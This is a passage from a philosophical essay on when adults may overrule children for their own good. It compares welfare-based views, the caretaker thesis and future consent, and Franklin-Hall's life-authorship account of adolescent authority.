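Brighouse illustrates this with a survey from one of the most deprived areas of the United Kingdom, in which children aged 7 to 14 ranked measures that might improve their lives. Safe, clean parks came near the top, along with stopping vicious dogs and school bullies. "More teachers and smaller classes" came last. Nothing on the list concerned poverty, housing or unemployment, and according to one of the researchers, the children thought that poor people lived in Rwanda. Brighouse concludes that policymakers could learn a lot from the list but would be wrong to treat it as final. I think he is right, though the survey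 doesn't distinguish children from adults very well. Many voters couldn't say how a tax credit affects them either, yet their votes are treated as binding.

Brighouse bases his main argument on a distinction he borrows from the economist Amartya Sen between welfare rights, such as rights to shelter and basic health care, and agency rights, which are rights to act on one's own judgment. Adults have both, and they can use their agency rights to give up things that their welfare rights would otherwise guarantee. A Kantian would explain this by saying that adults are moral agents with authority over their own lives. Brighouse finds that answer compelling but offers another for people who don't. He argues that a life usually goes better for someone who identifies with it, and that people mostly come to identify with what they have chosen. An adult may therefore be better off overall if she is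 free to give up some good for the sake of her deepest commitments.

Young children benefit much less from this freedom. They don't realize that skipping lunch will make them bad-tempered in the afternoon, or that rough play with the dog will set off their asthma. If they had adults' agency rights, they would endanger their present welfare and their chances of becoming adults who can use those rights. Brighouse thinks children do have agency rights in a weaker sense, since adults owe them help developing the abilities they will need.

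He adds that someone else can end up exercising a child's agency right. Parents control much of what a young child learns about other religions, and may take her to their own services whether or not she wants to go. Giving her an adult's right to religious freedom would mostly increase her parents' power over her. This is a good argument about a child of five, but it is weaker when applied to E, who at 16 could read what she liked and had to defend her refusal to a judge.

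Brighouse's comparison between a child and a spouse shows a limit of the argument from welfare. If a child has a friend who is bad for her, her parents may use "manipulative diversionary tactics", such as making it easy for her to play with other children. A husband has no right to manipulate his wife away from a bad friend, even for her obvious good, because he would be failing to take her seriously as his equal. She would surely object for that reason, and her objection would still hold if the manipulation worked and she was happier without the friend, because it concerns her standing rather than her welfare.

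### What would happen if children had adults' rights

Laura Purdy's case against equal rights for children depends more on what would happen if all children had the rights that adults have than on any one child's decisions. Part of her concern is that people need control and discipline to acquire the traits of a good adult life. She also expects that parents would lose important authority, more children would be homeless, and the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged people would grow and become harder to reverse. A 14-year-old with wealthy, attentive parents would probably stay in school whether or not the law required it, but one whose family needed money might well leave, and she would still be worse off for it at 30.

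Purdy wants parents and teachers to let children make some decisions before they turn 18. Matthew Lipman, in *A Commentary on Laura Purdy's In Their Best Interest?*, quotes her proposal for "supervised practice in making decisions", starting with small matters and moving on to more important ones. She would also make schooling universal and compulsory, partly because she doesn't trust parents to provide enough moral education.

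Lipman accepts most of this but thinks Purdy is too confident that lessons in critical thinking will prevent indoctrination. He says such lessons do little against strong prejudice. He would rather have children do philosophy together from an early age. If they need restraining, he writes, "the restraint should lie not in our judgment but in theirs". His worry matters for a defense based on consequences, because if adults teach a child badly, her years of obedience may do her less good than Purdy expects.

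Purdy's predictions seem likely to me, though no modern society has tested them by giving all children the full rights of adults. But they support general institutions such as compulsory schooling better than they support overruling a particular child. They also don't explain why we leave adults alone. A woman of 25 who can't read would probably gain a great deal from compulsory lessons, and society would gain too. Purdy could reply that the harms outweigh the benefits in her case, because she has less time left to benefit and would resent the lessons more.

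### The goods of childhood

To draw up such a balance, we have to know what is good for a child. Brighouse now distinguishes a child's immediate interests from the interests she will have as an adult, and thinks a happy childhood is valuable even if it contributes nothing to what comes later. He admits that he once wrote almost as if childhood were only a preparation for adult life, in which case we could judge everything in it by its results at 25.

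Brighouse asks us to imagine a world in which the drearier someone's childhood is, the better her adult life will be. Even there, the best parents might not be the ones who imposed the most dreariness. Some might reasonably allow their daughter a bit of fun, knowing that it would make her adult life worse. In the actual world, children who thrive mostly become adults who thrive, which he regards as a lucky fact about human nature. Since nobody can know what a child will care about as an adult, he thinks her parents should concentrate on how she is doing now.

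The dying six-year-old has no adult life to prepare for, but her parents have as strong a reason as any to give her the medicine.

Gheaus adds that some goods may belong only to childhood, or be easier to enjoy then. Philosophers have suggested fantasy play, a carefree outlook, spontaneous trust in one's parents and a sense that time has no limit. Some of these depend on freedom. A girl who spends every waking hour practicing the violin may become a great musician, and Gheaus notes that people disagree about whether such an upbringing violates a child's rights. If the goods of childhood matter, the free time she missed is a loss, even if she is grateful for the training at 30. A child's interests therefore include liberty, and overprotective parents can fail to protect those interests.

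### Making up for what a child lacks

Some ways of benefiting a child also seem harder to justify than others, even when the benefits are equal. Paternalism is compensatory when it makes up for an ability the person lacks, and non-compensatory when it benefits her in some other way. The father who insists on warm pajamas is making up for his daughter's ignorance about cold nights. Telling her that Santa Claus is real may make her happier, but it doesn't make up for anything she lacks, and it works only because she believes what he tells her.

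Compensatory paternalism is easier to defend, because it makes up for the weaknesses that seemed to entitle adults to interfere with children in the first place. Non-compensatory paternalism needs some other justification. Telling a child that Santa Claus exists is probably harmless. But suppose a ten-year-old asks her parents whether her grandmother is dying, and they lie and say no so that she will enjoy the summer. She has asked for the truth and can understand it. Many people would think her parents wrong her, even if she does enjoy the summer.

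A defender of interest protection can often explain such cases by pointing to later harm. The girl may stop trusting her parents, or regret that she never said goodbye. But if we stipulate that she loses nothing, the lie is justified on a purely welfare-based view. Allowing only compensatory paternalism gives a better result, but it requires admitting that a benefit to the child isn't always enough to justify paternalism.

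The limit also protects some adults, such as townsperson C, who can give up sugar without help and so lacks nothing that the official could make up for. But B lacks the self-control to resist temptation, so adding B to the merchants' database would be compensatory in the same way as the warm pajamas.

### The same scales for everyone

Grill accepts that children and adults are alike in this respect. His single standard gives different results for them because children usually gain more from interference and lose less by it. Interference can't spoil a person's systematic plans if she makes none, or interrupt her project of shaping her own life if she doesn't yet think of herself as shaping it. Children are also used to taking orders, and doing so carries less stigma for them.

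The point about stigma seems true but makes me uneasy. People can get used to being controlled because others have long controlled them unfairly, and it would be odd if that unfairness helped to justify more control. Grill is aware of this and says that many young children are oppressed, and that describing them as having no proper will of their own helps to keep them oppressed.

Another reason for the difference is that childhood is usually shorter than adult life, so a restriction that takes some freedom from a child now may give her more over her life as a whole. Grill warns against confusing this increase in freedom with respect for autonomy, which includes letting people make choices that will leave them less free. *Respect for Autonomy or Promotion of Autonomy* argues that public policy should promote children's autonomy and respect adults', because autonomy contributes to well-being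 by helping people settle on good commitments. This reasoning works well for most people, but it leaves open how policy should treat a man of 45 who has never settled on any commitments.

### Putting numbers on the infected foot

Godwin's two patients with infected feet, aged 12 and 42, make it possible to see how a single standard would work. The survival rates, 99% with amputation and 50% with antibiotics alone, come from Godwin's case, but the other numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a year of life after amputation is worth 0.85 of a year with both feet, and that a patient who survives has N years left. The expected gain from amputation, in years of full value, is

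(0.99 × 0.85 − 0.5) × N, or about 0.34N.

The child has 70 years left if she survives, so she gains about 23.9 years. The adult has 40 left and gains about 13.7. If forcing the operation on either patient would be as bad for that patient as losing 18 years of life, the physician should overrule the child but not the adult, as most people think he should. He reaches this result while giving a year of life the same weight for both patients, and a loss of liberty the same weight for both.

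But if the loss of liberty is set at 18, the physician should overrule anyone with more than about 53 years left. Both patients expect to live to 82 if they survive, so with that life expectancy the physician should overrule anyone younger than about 29. An otherwise healthy woman of 25 would gain about 19.5 years and would lose her foot against her will. A 12-year-old with another illness that left her only 40 years to live would be as free to refuse as the 42-year-old.

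Giving the patient's liberty a weight of 22 would put the line very close to age 18. But if antibiotics alone offered a 30% chance of survival instead of 50%, amputation would be worth about 0.54N, and the same weight would put the line at about 41. No fixed weight puts the line at 18 for every illness. Grill could say that liberty weighs less for children, and for a small child it surely does. But to match the law, the weight would have to jump on the patient's eighteenth birthday, and her interests don't change that suddenly.

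The result also depends on treating the loss of liberty as a fixed amount. If the harm lies in having to live in a body that somebody else altered against your will, it grows in proportion to N, the number of years left. N then cancels out, and the weighing gives the same result for the child and the adult.

The figure of 0.85 is also questionable. If life without the foot were worth less than about 0.51 of life with it, amputation would be a bad bet at any age. Both patients said they would rather take their chances, so perhaps they value life without the foot that little. The physician could accept the adult's valuation and replace the child's with his own, but then he would be deferring to the adult's choice, not just weighing interests.

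### Godwin's charge

Godwin suspects that most people weigh the interests of children and adults differently. They may care more about humiliation and bodily integrity for adults, and more about welfare for children. Or they may judge the treatment of children by its results and the treatment of adults by their rights, much as Robert Nozick spoke of "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". People defend a harsh upbringing by saying that their parents did the same and they turned out fine, but hardly anyone defends coercing a 40-year-old by saying that he will turn out well by 60. Either way, Godwin argues, we give unequal weight to interests that children and adults share, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that people's interests count equally.

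Children have more years to lose than adults, but Godwin argues that this doesn't explain our greater concern for them. If it did, our concern would decline steadily with age, whereas it seems to drop sharply when people become adults. The invented numbers support this, since a calculation based on remaining years shows no sudden change at eighteen.

I think the charge succeeds against common practice but not against Grill. Equal consideration doesn't require equal treatment when people have different amounts at stake. A four-year-old whose mother picks her up and carries her out of a shop probably does lose less than a grown woman would. Grill's standard becomes unfair only if we assume, without checking, that every child loses less. A humiliated 15-year-old may well suffer as much as an adult, and if she does, her humiliation should count for as much.

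Brighouse's view is more open to objection, because he admits that many children nearing maturity also benefit from acting on their own judgment, and that some 14-year-olds seem to judge politics better than many lifelong voters do. He replies that the state needs a general rule and that such children only have to wait. That is a reasonable answer about voting, but it doesn't help a 12-year-old who doesn't want her foot amputated, because she would lose it before she was old enough to decide.

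### Imprudent adults

If welfare justifies overruling a child, it should also justify overruling an adult who would benefit as much and mind as little. Defenders of interest protection can avoid this conclusion in several ways.

Brighouse argues that people have an agency right when they are competent enough to protect their own interests better than others could. Adults usually meet this condition, partly because they are more competent than children and partly because it is hard to design an institution that would look after them. Parents may still know what is good for their grown son, but they are badly placed to act on it.

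This is true of most families, but it makes an adult's liberty depend on the lack of a good alternative. Brighouse accepts that people don't have the right where feasible arrangements would protect their interests better. If the town's database kept B healthy without making B miserable, B would have no right to buy sweets. Many people would think B had the right all along and the database violated it.

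Gheaus points to a difference that doesn't depend on competence, which is that children are new to the world. She thinks that even people who came into existence fully grown and fully rational would need protection from their own misinformed decisions until they had gained some experience. This helps to distinguish a teenager from a 50-year-old gambler, who has had decades to learn what gambling does to him. But people can be new to a particular decision at any age, and the 42-year-old has no more experience of losing a foot than the 12-year-old has.

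Grill can consistently accept some paternalism over imprudent adults, because he thinks nobody is exempt from it and a person's will is one consideration to weigh alongside her good. How much he would have to accept depends on how heavily a refusal counts. If it counts for a lot, few adults will lose their freedom, but many teenagers will gain some. If it counts for little, B would be put in the database.

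Someone who wants B to be free to buy sweets no matter how well the database works has to hold that no gain in health can outweigh B's choice. Brennan's model allows this, since a mature person's rights protect even choices that don't serve her welfare. But a 15-year-old may have as much at stake in making her own choices as B has, so B's interests alone can't explain why B's choice has this special weight.

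## The caretaker thesis: deciding for the adult the child will become

Defenders of the caretaker thesis value self-determination for its own sake, so they think an adult may buy sweets whatever the sweets do to her health. For the same reason, they support paternalism over children. They think self-determination is too important to leave to people who can't yet exercise it, because a child who runs her own life at eight may ruin her chances of running it at 28. They conclude that an adult must take care of it for her in the meantime, deciding as she would if she were competent, with regard to the self-determining adult she will become.

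David Archard sets out the caretaker thesis in his book *Children: Rights and Childhood* as the rival of child liberationism, the view that children should have the same basic rights as adults. According to Lugtig (1996), in *A Review of David Archard's Children*, the thesis holds that adults must deny children self-determination now so that the children can exercise it when they come of age. It also requires whoever decides for children to consider both their present interests and those of the adults they will become. Archard criticizes both the caretaker thesis and liberationism.

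The thesis is attractive because a single value explains both why we overrule children and why we leave adults alone. An adult may take up a sport that could cripple her, though she would be less free afterwards. A child is not allowed to limit her adult self's freedom in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers several reasons for the difference. A child can't yet make considered choices, or she can reason well enough but lacks the experience to appreciate what she is choosing. What happens in childhood also shapes the whole of later life, and mostly can't be undone, whereas an adult is better placed to change course. An earlier version of the entry also said that a life with choices in it is more valuable than one without. That seems true, but it would count just as much against the adult's dangerous sport.

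Archard objects that the thesis denies self-determination to children as a group without asking how competent each of them is. The objection is serious because the caretaker may decide for the child only while she can't decide for herself. E understood her refusal of blood as well as most adults would have. A would-be caretaker would first have to show that she still couldn't exercise self-determination, which would require one of the other grounds, such as incompetence or the lack of a settled will.

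Lugtig, a former social worker, raises a different worry, based on experience with homeless teenagers. Many of them wanted love and guidance from adults, but the state offered them only their families or a substitute, often an institution, and they spoke of abuse in both. They were too young to get public money to live on their own. Independence with support would have helped them, and a caretaker can give a 16-year-old a great deal of care without having the power to overrule her.

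### Two standards that can conflict

A caretaker who decides as a child would if the child were competent may not be deciding well for the adult that child will become. Imagine an 11-year-old gymnast, Rosa, who wins a place at an elite training center. Her doctor warns that training at that level will probably leave her with constant back pain by 40, but Rosa shrugs this off. If she understood constant pain as an adult does and loved gymnastics just as much, she might well still go, since adult athletes knowingly make the same trade. But suppose her parents have good reason to think that she will lose interest in gymnastics by 20. The adult Rosa would then have the pain and not care much about the medals. Her parents should let her go if they decide as a competent Rosa would, but keep her at home if they decide for the adult she will become.

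A competent Rosa might take her later self into account, but plenty of competent adults don't consider theirs. If her parents insist that she would be more prudent than most adults, they have stopped asking what Rosa would choose and are asking instead what a sensible person would choose for her.

The two standards also conflict in E's case. The judges accepted that E was competent, so what she would choose if competent is what she did choose, and on the first standard the doctors should have withheld the blood. On the second, they would have to consider E at 30, which favours giving the blood because she has to survive to reach that age. By then she might have left her faith, or she might still resent the order.

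Either standard can differ from the child's best interests, because competent people sometimes choose against their own welfare, as when they give away a kidney or die for their beliefs. A caretaker who chose as the child would choose might therefore have to sacrifice the child's welfare, which few parents would do and few courts would allow.

The first standard has also been used in the theory of rights. On the choice theory, young children have no rights because they can't exercise them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, H. L. A. Hart, the theory's best-known defender, allowed that children could have rights if adults exercised them on their behalf until they could do it themselves. A question raised in the entry is how these representatives would be chosen. A child's parents are the obvious candidates, but being her parent doesn't make someone good at guessing what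 she would choose. The child also can't enforce the representative's duty, so someone else would have to. In England judges do this, and they mainly consider her welfare.

### Rawls, Dworkin and the child's later approval

John Rawls gave the best-known statement of the first standard. When we decide for other people, he thought, we should make the choice we expect they would make "if they were at the age of reason and deciding rationally". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this could refer either to the adult the child will actually become or to a grown-up version of the child as she is today, with her childish beliefs and desires removed.

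The entry rejects the grown-up version of the child because it isn't clear what would be left of her without her childish beliefs and desires, or what should replace them. This is plainly right about a two-year-old. A grown-up version of the girl with the bunny pajamas wouldn't want them. It is less convincing about a 12-year-old who is shy, loyal to her friends and happiest around horses. She would still be recognizable if we corrected her mistakes about money and distance. But we would also have to decide how ambitious she is, how much risk she likes and what she thinks about God, and perhaps nothing about her at 12 settles that.

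Dworkin relies on the adult the child will actually become. In his 1971 essay he describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later recognize the wisdom of the restrictions. He calls this "future-oriented consent". It is usually called future consent, meaning the approval that a person overruled now is expected to give later. A child who dies young can never give this consent. Schroeder makes a bolder bet, that the choices will turn out to have been the child's own.

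Dworkin thinks parents are entitled to interfere, and even have a duty to, because children lack some of the abilities that rational decisions require and could come to permanent harm. Children find it very hard to wait for a reward, for example. The prospect of the child's later approval only limits what parents may do and is not the source of their right to interfere. It is a sensible limit, because a father can ask himself whether his daughter will one day see why he made her wear warm pajamas, and also whether she will see why he slapped her for refusing.

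Future consent is much less convincing as the whole justification. Consent usually gives permission because it comes before the act. If a man secretly empties his sister's savings account and buys shares that triple in value, she may be delighted, but he still had no right to take the money. In Dworkin's own example, Odysseus knows what the Sirens' song will do to him, so he orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he later begs them to untie him. The sailors are carrying out his decision when they ignore his begging, whereas the girl in the bunny pajamas never gave her father any such order.

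Dworkin also discusses a third kind of consent, which nobody actually gives. He suggests that rational adults, knowing that they are sometimes weak or ignorant, would agree in advance to some limits on their liberty, as a kind of "social insurance". They would agree most readily to limits that protect goods such as health, which people need whatever else they want. He notes that people already defend compulsory schooling in this way. If a caretaker interferes only to protect such goods, he doesn't need to know much about the adult the child will become.

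### How an upbringing can produce its own approval

Most parents also interfere for other reasons, and the main difficulty for future consent arises in those cases. Suppose Ana's parents defend making her do something by predicting that she will approve of it as an adult. She will judge it by the values she has then, many of which will come from her upbringing, including what her parents are making her do now. Her parents are therefore partly producing the approval that is supposed to justify their interference. Grill credits this point to Archard, who notes that interference may turn a child into the sort of adult who consents to it.

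Archard also notes that several different ways of treating a child might each produce an adult who approves of having been treated that way. Suppose Ana is 12 and lives on a remote dairy farm. The nearest secondary school is in the city, so her parents can either send her there to board or teach her at home and have her help with the cows. Ana objects to both, because she dreads leaving home and hates getting up at five for the milking.

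If a girl's parents keep her at home, by 30 she is running the farm, proud of the herd and close to her family. If they send her to boarding school, by 30 she is a barrister who loves her work and her friends. Either way, she is glad that her parents took no notice of her objections, whether those were complaints about the mornings on the farm or tears at the station. As a barrister, she thinks the farm would have wasted her abilities, while as a farmer, she thinks boarding school would have deprived her of everything she cares about.

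Whichever plan Ana's parents choose, the adult she becomes will therefore approve of it and condemn the other. They can truthfully say of either plan that she will thank them for it. They can't decide between the plans by asking what the adult Ana would want, because the answer depends on which plan they choose.

The test can also fail in the other direction. Perhaps Ana would always envy the life she didn't have. As a farmer, she would wish her parents had sent her away, and as a barrister, she would wish they had kept her at home. Her parents would then lose Dworkin's wager whatever they did, even if both plans were reasonable.

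How serious this problem is depends on how much parents can shape a child's values. Archard (2014), in *Children*, quotes John Locke on both sides. Locke wrote that nine people in ten are what they are because of their education, and that we may think of a young child as "white paper or wax". But he also thought that God had stamped certain characters on people's minds, which others can mend a little but hardly transform. If children were simply wax, every competent parent could be sure of their later approval, and that approval would be worthless as a justification. But many adults think their parents treated them badly, so parents who rely on later approval do take some risk.

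I don't think it matters much that Ana would approve of either future. Her parents need a reason that permits what they do, and more than one plan can be permissible. We should worry more about a third plan, in which her parents keep her at home, teach her that women who leave the valley come to a bad end, and burn the letters her cousin sends from the city. At 30 Ana has never been anywhere else and is deeply grateful to them. If later approval is enough to justify a plan, this one is justified too.

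### Repairing the appeal to later approval

One way to exclude the third plan is to ignore any approval that the interference itself produced. Taken strictly, this would exclude nearly all approval, since every adult's values owe something to her upbringing. A more reasonable test is whether she would also have approved if her parents hadn't interfered. Brushing a three-year-old's teeth against her will passes, because most adults whose parents did this are glad of it, and most whose parents neglected it wish they hadn't. Vaccinations and warm pajamas probably pass too. Sending Ana to boarding school fails because only the barrister is glad of it, and keeping her on the farm fails for the same reason.

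This version therefore supports interference to protect health, much as Dworkin's insurance does. It gives little support to decisions about the direction of a child's life, the ones parents most often defend by saying that the child will thank them later. It may also exclude too much. A boy who hated learning to read may be glad of it only because the lessons showed him what books are like. The lessons produced his approval, but they did so by helping him understand something.

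Perhaps we should ask instead whether she would still approve after learning how she came to approve. The barrister can know why her parents sent her away and still be glad that they did. The Ana who never left the valley might stop being grateful if she found out that her parents had burned the letters. But if they shaped her values thoroughly enough, her approval will survive even that discovery, because she will think they were right to burn them.

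Another repair is to require that the child still have real options when she grows up. Joel Feinberg thought children had a right to this. *Foundation of Child’s Right to Open Future* quotes him as saying that adults can violate the right "in advance", before the child is old enough to use the options. The third plan clearly fails this requirement, because Ana at 30 has no qualifications and knows nobody outside the valley.

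Parents can't keep every option open, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gifted child whose intensive musical training rules out other careers but is necessary for the one he finds fulfilling. It adds that there is no definite way to count a person's options, that some options are worthless, and that a child isn't harmed by lacking the chance to become a soloist on every instrument in the orchestra. The entry recommends aiming for enough options to make reasonable life choices possible. By that standard, Ana's parents could choose either of the first two plans, provided that she takes her exams if she stays on the farm, or comes home often enough to know what farming involves if she boards.

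William Ruddick's "prospect provision principle" is a more definite proposal of the same kind. *Mapping the adolescent landscape* (Tucker, 2018) reports that the principle requires parents to prepare a child for the range of futures that they and the people they respect think likely, and that each future must be acceptable to both parent and child. This suits Ana rather well, since her parents can see that she might end up on the farm or in the city and so must prepare her for both. But I think it is a mistake to require the parents' acceptance, at least if that lets them leave out a future that only they would mind. If they could never accept a daughter who left their church, they would have no duty to prepare her for life outside it, even though she might need that preparation more than any other.

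Clayton goes further in *Independence for Children*, arguing that parents owe young children an upbringing guided by ideals and reasons the children can later accept, whatever religious or ethical values they hold as adults. Since parents don't know what those values will be, they would have to rely on reasons that make sense from many points of view, which makes it much harder for them to produce the later approval that would justify their decisions. They could teach a child to read because she will need to, but they couldn't keep her on the farm because God wants her there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an earlier version of Clayton's view would condemn most conscientious parents, because they bring up their children in the way of life they believe is best. His proposal also works only if the child really could come to hold different values, since parents who had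 already fixed her values could easily find reasons to match them.

So the upbringing must also leave her ability to make decisions undamaged. Grill thinks that if it does, the fact that she would have approved of several different upbringings is less of a problem. This seems right to me, because approval means something only if the person could have withheld it. The barrister and the farmer can both think about what their parents did and criticize it, but the Ana who never left the valley can't, because her parents made sure she never learned how.

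Tucker's thesis shows that kind parents can do this sort of damage too. Tucker quotes the philosopher Hugh LaFollette, who thinks people who get no practice making decisions end up less autonomous, so adults should treat children as if they were already partly autonomous. Tucker would decide what a six-year-old wears outside on a cold day, but would only advise a 16-year-old to take a coat and would let him leave in a T-shirt. Parents who make every decision for their son until he is 18 fail to protect the autonomy that a caretaker is supposed to protect. The caretaker thesis therefore requires adults to start handing over decisions well before the child grows up, including some the child will get wrong.

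People disagree about what counts as damage. Many liberals think an autonomous person must be able to question and revise her deepest commitments. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes Eamonn Callan's reply that autonomy may also be the ability to keep a commitment for good reasons. A woman raised in a strict faith who has kept it through serious doubts may be better at this than someone whose parents taught her to keep an open mind about everything. It would be unfair to call her judgment damaged. At a minimum, though, she should be able to understand the case against her faith and to leave if it convinces her.

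With these repairs, the caretaker thesis no longer depends much on the child's later approval. If Ana can think for herself at 30 and has other lives open to her, her parents have given her most of what the thesis requires, whether or not she thanks them. Her thanks wouldn't excuse them if she had neither. Whether she approves is still useful evidence, because an adult who can judge her childhood clearly and condemns it has probably noticed a real fault in it.

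### No earlier self to consult

The repairs help parents choose among upbringings, but they don't show why a child's refusal today should give way to what she will want in 20 years. Grill finds this the most troubling part of the idea. We don't normally put a person's future preferences ahead of her present ones. A 25-year-old smoker may be fairly sure that at 60 she will wish somebody had made her stop, but her doctor still has no right to lock her in a room until the craving passes. Grill argues that if we treat a child differently, we must already be assuming either that she is incompetent and so has no will to respect, or that something is temporarily distorting her choices. He rejects both as general descriptions of children.

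A caretaker could answer that he is asking what the child would want now if she could think clearly, not putting the future ahead of the present. We ask the same about adults who can't think clearly. The philosopher Donald VanDeVeer argued in 1986 that paternalism toward such an adult is justified if she would have consented to it had her normal capacities for deliberation and choice not been impaired. He insists that this test be "individualized", meaning that we must ask what this particular person would have consented to, not what a reasonable person would.

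Suppose a diabetic man's blood sugar drops so low that he becomes confused and angrily pushes away a glass of juice. His wife may press it on him because she knows that he always drinks it when he is well. Now suppose a delirious woman who has been a committed Jehovah's Witness for 30 years needs blood. VanDeVeer's test rules out a transfusion for her, even though most people would want one, because we know she would refuse it if her mind were clear.

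In both cases someone can look back at what the person chose when they were well. A child, as Grill said, has no such earlier state, so when Ana cries at the station, her parents can't consult a mature view of boarding school that she once held. They can ask what most sensible people would want, but VanDeVeer rules that out. They can also ask what she will think later, but that depends on whether they put her on the train.

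VanDeVeer's test works for children who are temporarily impaired. If a feverish eight-year-old shouts that she never wants to see her best friend again, her mother can safely ignore it, because she knows what the girl thought yesterday. But we would treat a feverish adult the same way. A rested, healthy eight-year-old is not impaired relative to her own normal condition, so the test doesn't permit her mother to overrule her. If the mother replied that an eight-year-old's normal condition is itself an impairment, she would be comparing her daughter with adults, which is the appeal to incompetence again.

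Grill thinks a better way to respect a child's future self is probably to encourage her particular nature in its most promising direction. He takes the idea from the philosopher Norvin Richards, who suggests that we can respect a child by attending to her personality and potential as well as to what she wants. Ana's parents have some evidence of her nature. They know that she is patient with animals, argues about everything, and has hated being indoors since she could walk. If Locke was right that education can hardly alter some character traits, these aren't simply the product of her upbringing. Knowing them could help her parents decide between the farm and the school, but Ana has refused both, and her temperament doesn't show why they may overrule her.

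## Whether the authority must be temporary

Ana's parents could also tell her at the station that in six years nobody will be able to send her anywhere. Most parents can say something like this, and it makes their authority easier to accept. Franklin-Hall thinks this time limit is a large part of what justifies their authority. He holds that we may treat two people with the same abilities differently just because one is at the start of life and the other is in the middle.

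### Low standards for freedom and high hopes for education

Franklin-Hall agrees that incompetence justifies overruling young children. His puzzle is about adolescents aged roughly 14 to 18. Liberal societies set a low threshold for adult freedom so that almost every adult counts as an equal, and most teenagers reach it well before they leave school. But parents and teachers also want teenagers to learn to persevere, question the beliefs they grew up with, and get on with people unlike themselves, and to have a wide choice of work when they finish school. These goals take longer to achieve than the threshold for adult freedom.

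If adults lost their authority at the threshold of competence, a competent 15-year-old could leave school before finishing. Persuasion would keep some students there, but people often don't see the value of a subject until they have half learned it. Raising the threshold only for her would hold her to a standard that many adults fail. Her teachers can't appeal to her future freedom either, because that reason doesn't entitle anyone to overrule an equally competent adult. Franklin-Hall calls this the Dilemma of Liberal Education, in which liberals seem to have to give up either their respect for autonomy or their ambitions for the young.

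### Life authorship

Franklin-Hall's solution relies on life authorship, meaning control over the main direction of one's whole life rather than over single choices. He describes a man with a successful career and family who is easily swayed by advertisers and spends much of each day feeding a caffeine addiction. Many of this man's single choices show little self-government, but most people would say that he runs his own life. A man who eats and drinks exactly as he means to, but whose family picked his wife and his trade, has much less life authorship.

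Respecting life authorship means making sure people have the education, leisure and real choice of work and family they would need to plan their lives if they wanted to, without pushing them to do so. Franklin-Hall's model is the women's movement, which demanded that women have the same power as men over how work and family shaped their lives.

Adults who had to live under the rules for teenagers would lose much of their control over their lives as a whole. A teenager loses far less, because she can still take charge of her life later. Franklin-Hall compares the teenager's restrictions with the helplessness of infancy, which doesn't make anyone's life as a whole less self-directed. A mother may therefore be stricter with her 16-year-old than with her 22-year-old, even if she admits that the younger one is more mature.

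Franklin-Hall's argument supports restricting a young person only if she has not yet taken up adult roles, so that the restrictions don't interrupt a life already under way. Everyone must also know that she will get full authority in a few years as a matter of course. Finally, the restrictions must sincerely aim at her good and be likely to achieve it. If she would do better by deciding for herself, even if only because she would learn from her mistakes, the argument does not justify stopping her.

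Neither the condition about roles nor the condition about public knowledge is enough on its own. Suppose a government took charge of every citizen's life from age 45 to 49, for the citizens' own benefit, and then handed it back. Everyone would know when the government's control would end, but people would lose businesses and marriages they had spent 20 years building. Now suppose that in some society women pass from their father's authority to their husband's. A 30-year-old woman there may never have had a role she chose, so there is no self-directed life to interrupt, but nobody intends to give her authority over her life at any age.

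One objection is that teenagers lack adult roles partly because adults forbid them to take any. Franklin-Hall accepts this but sees some good in it, since a 16-year-old can try out different futures without living with the results for decades. But some 16-year-olds have a baby, or have run the family shop since a parent died. Their lives are already under way, yet the law still treats them as minors. His account seems to require giving them authority early, at least over matters that belong to those roles.

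The account also gives Godwin's physician a better reason for treating the two patients with infected feet differently. He can tell the younger patient that she is at the beginning of her life and the man is in the middle of his, which is true however well either of them reasons. (At 12 she is a little younger than the adolescents Franklin-Hall has in mind.) This explains why overruling her is less of an affront, but it explains less well why nobody may overrule the man, because most people could still control the main direction of their lives after losing a foot. The same problem arises with the husband who forces his wife into different pajamas, since he doesn't change the direction of her life either.

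To explain those cases, Franklin-Hall has to appeal to the equal authority that competent adults have over themselves, much as Darwall does. He even allows that spouses who sincerely regard each other as equals may occasionally overrule each other out of love. Life authorship is best understood as explaining why teenagers are an exception to a rule about adults, which must be defended separately.

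### Choices that cannot wait

Decisions that can't be postponed are a problem for the argument that restrictions do teenagers little harm because they can choose later. A pregnant 15-year-old can't wait until she is 18 to decide what to do, and athletes and musicians often have to start their careers in childhood.

Franklin-Hall first sets aside some easier cases. When it is best for the teenager to decide for herself, there is no paternalistic reason to interfere. If her plan depends on other people's time and money, fairness limits how much they must give. Anyone old enough to have deep moral or religious convictions also has rights of conscience, because being made to violate such convictions damages self-respect at any age, so nobody may force a teenager to have an abortion.

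In the remaining cases, Franklin-Hall asks whether the restriction would still leave the teenager an adequate range of options as an adult. The range is adequate if she can pursue knowledge, faith, close relationships, children, useful work and leisure in various combinations, even if some ways of pursuing them are closed to her. He provisionally concludes that parents may stop a teenager from rashly leaving school for a career in sport, but that nobody may force her to carry a pregnancy to term.

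By this test, Rosa's parents may keep her away from the gymnastics center because she will have plenty of other things to do with her life. That is a little cold, since Rosa would permanently lose the option she wanted most. Few adults would feel that someone who closed off the career they cared about had respected their authority over their own lives, even if many other careers remained open.

Franklin-Hall doesn't discuss blood transfusions, but if forcing an abortion on a teenager violates her right of conscience, forcing blood on E would seem to violate hers too. Franklin-Hall's account would then count against the Court of Appeal's decision, even though it supports a great deal of authority over 16-year-olds. The judges could answer that a girl who dies at 16 never gets to direct her own life. That is a strong reason, but it would have to outweigh a right that Franklin-Hall thinks she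 already has.

### Why preparation should end at 18 and not at 30

Some writers think of childhood as preparation, meant to produce a young adult with the richest possible options and the best possible ability to choose among them. Grill doubts that people are at their most autonomous at 18, and asks why there should be a single moment in life to prepare for, and why it shouldn't come at 30, especially if society arranged people's twenties as further preparation.

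Franklin-Hall thinks the age of majority is largely a convention, which each society may set according to how its young people can best join adult life. He doesn't claim that anyone is at her best at 18. Brain research doesn't settle what the age should be, because brains go on maturing into the mid-twenties, and nobody proposes using brain scans to decide whether old people are competent.

But a society can't set the age of adulthood wherever it likes. People need enough time to choose their projects and the order in which to pursue them, and those who want children can't wait indefinitely. The longer a society postpones adulthood, the more often young people will take on adult responsibilities anyway. The age should also fit with other institutions. For example, the state shouldn't draft people who can't vote.

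These limits make a good case against extending the authority to age 30 but a weak one against extending it to 21. They also depend on how long people live. Franklin-Hall accepts that for "a race of Methuselahs", the apprenticeship might last one or two hundred years, although he warns against assuming that a longer one would be beneficial.

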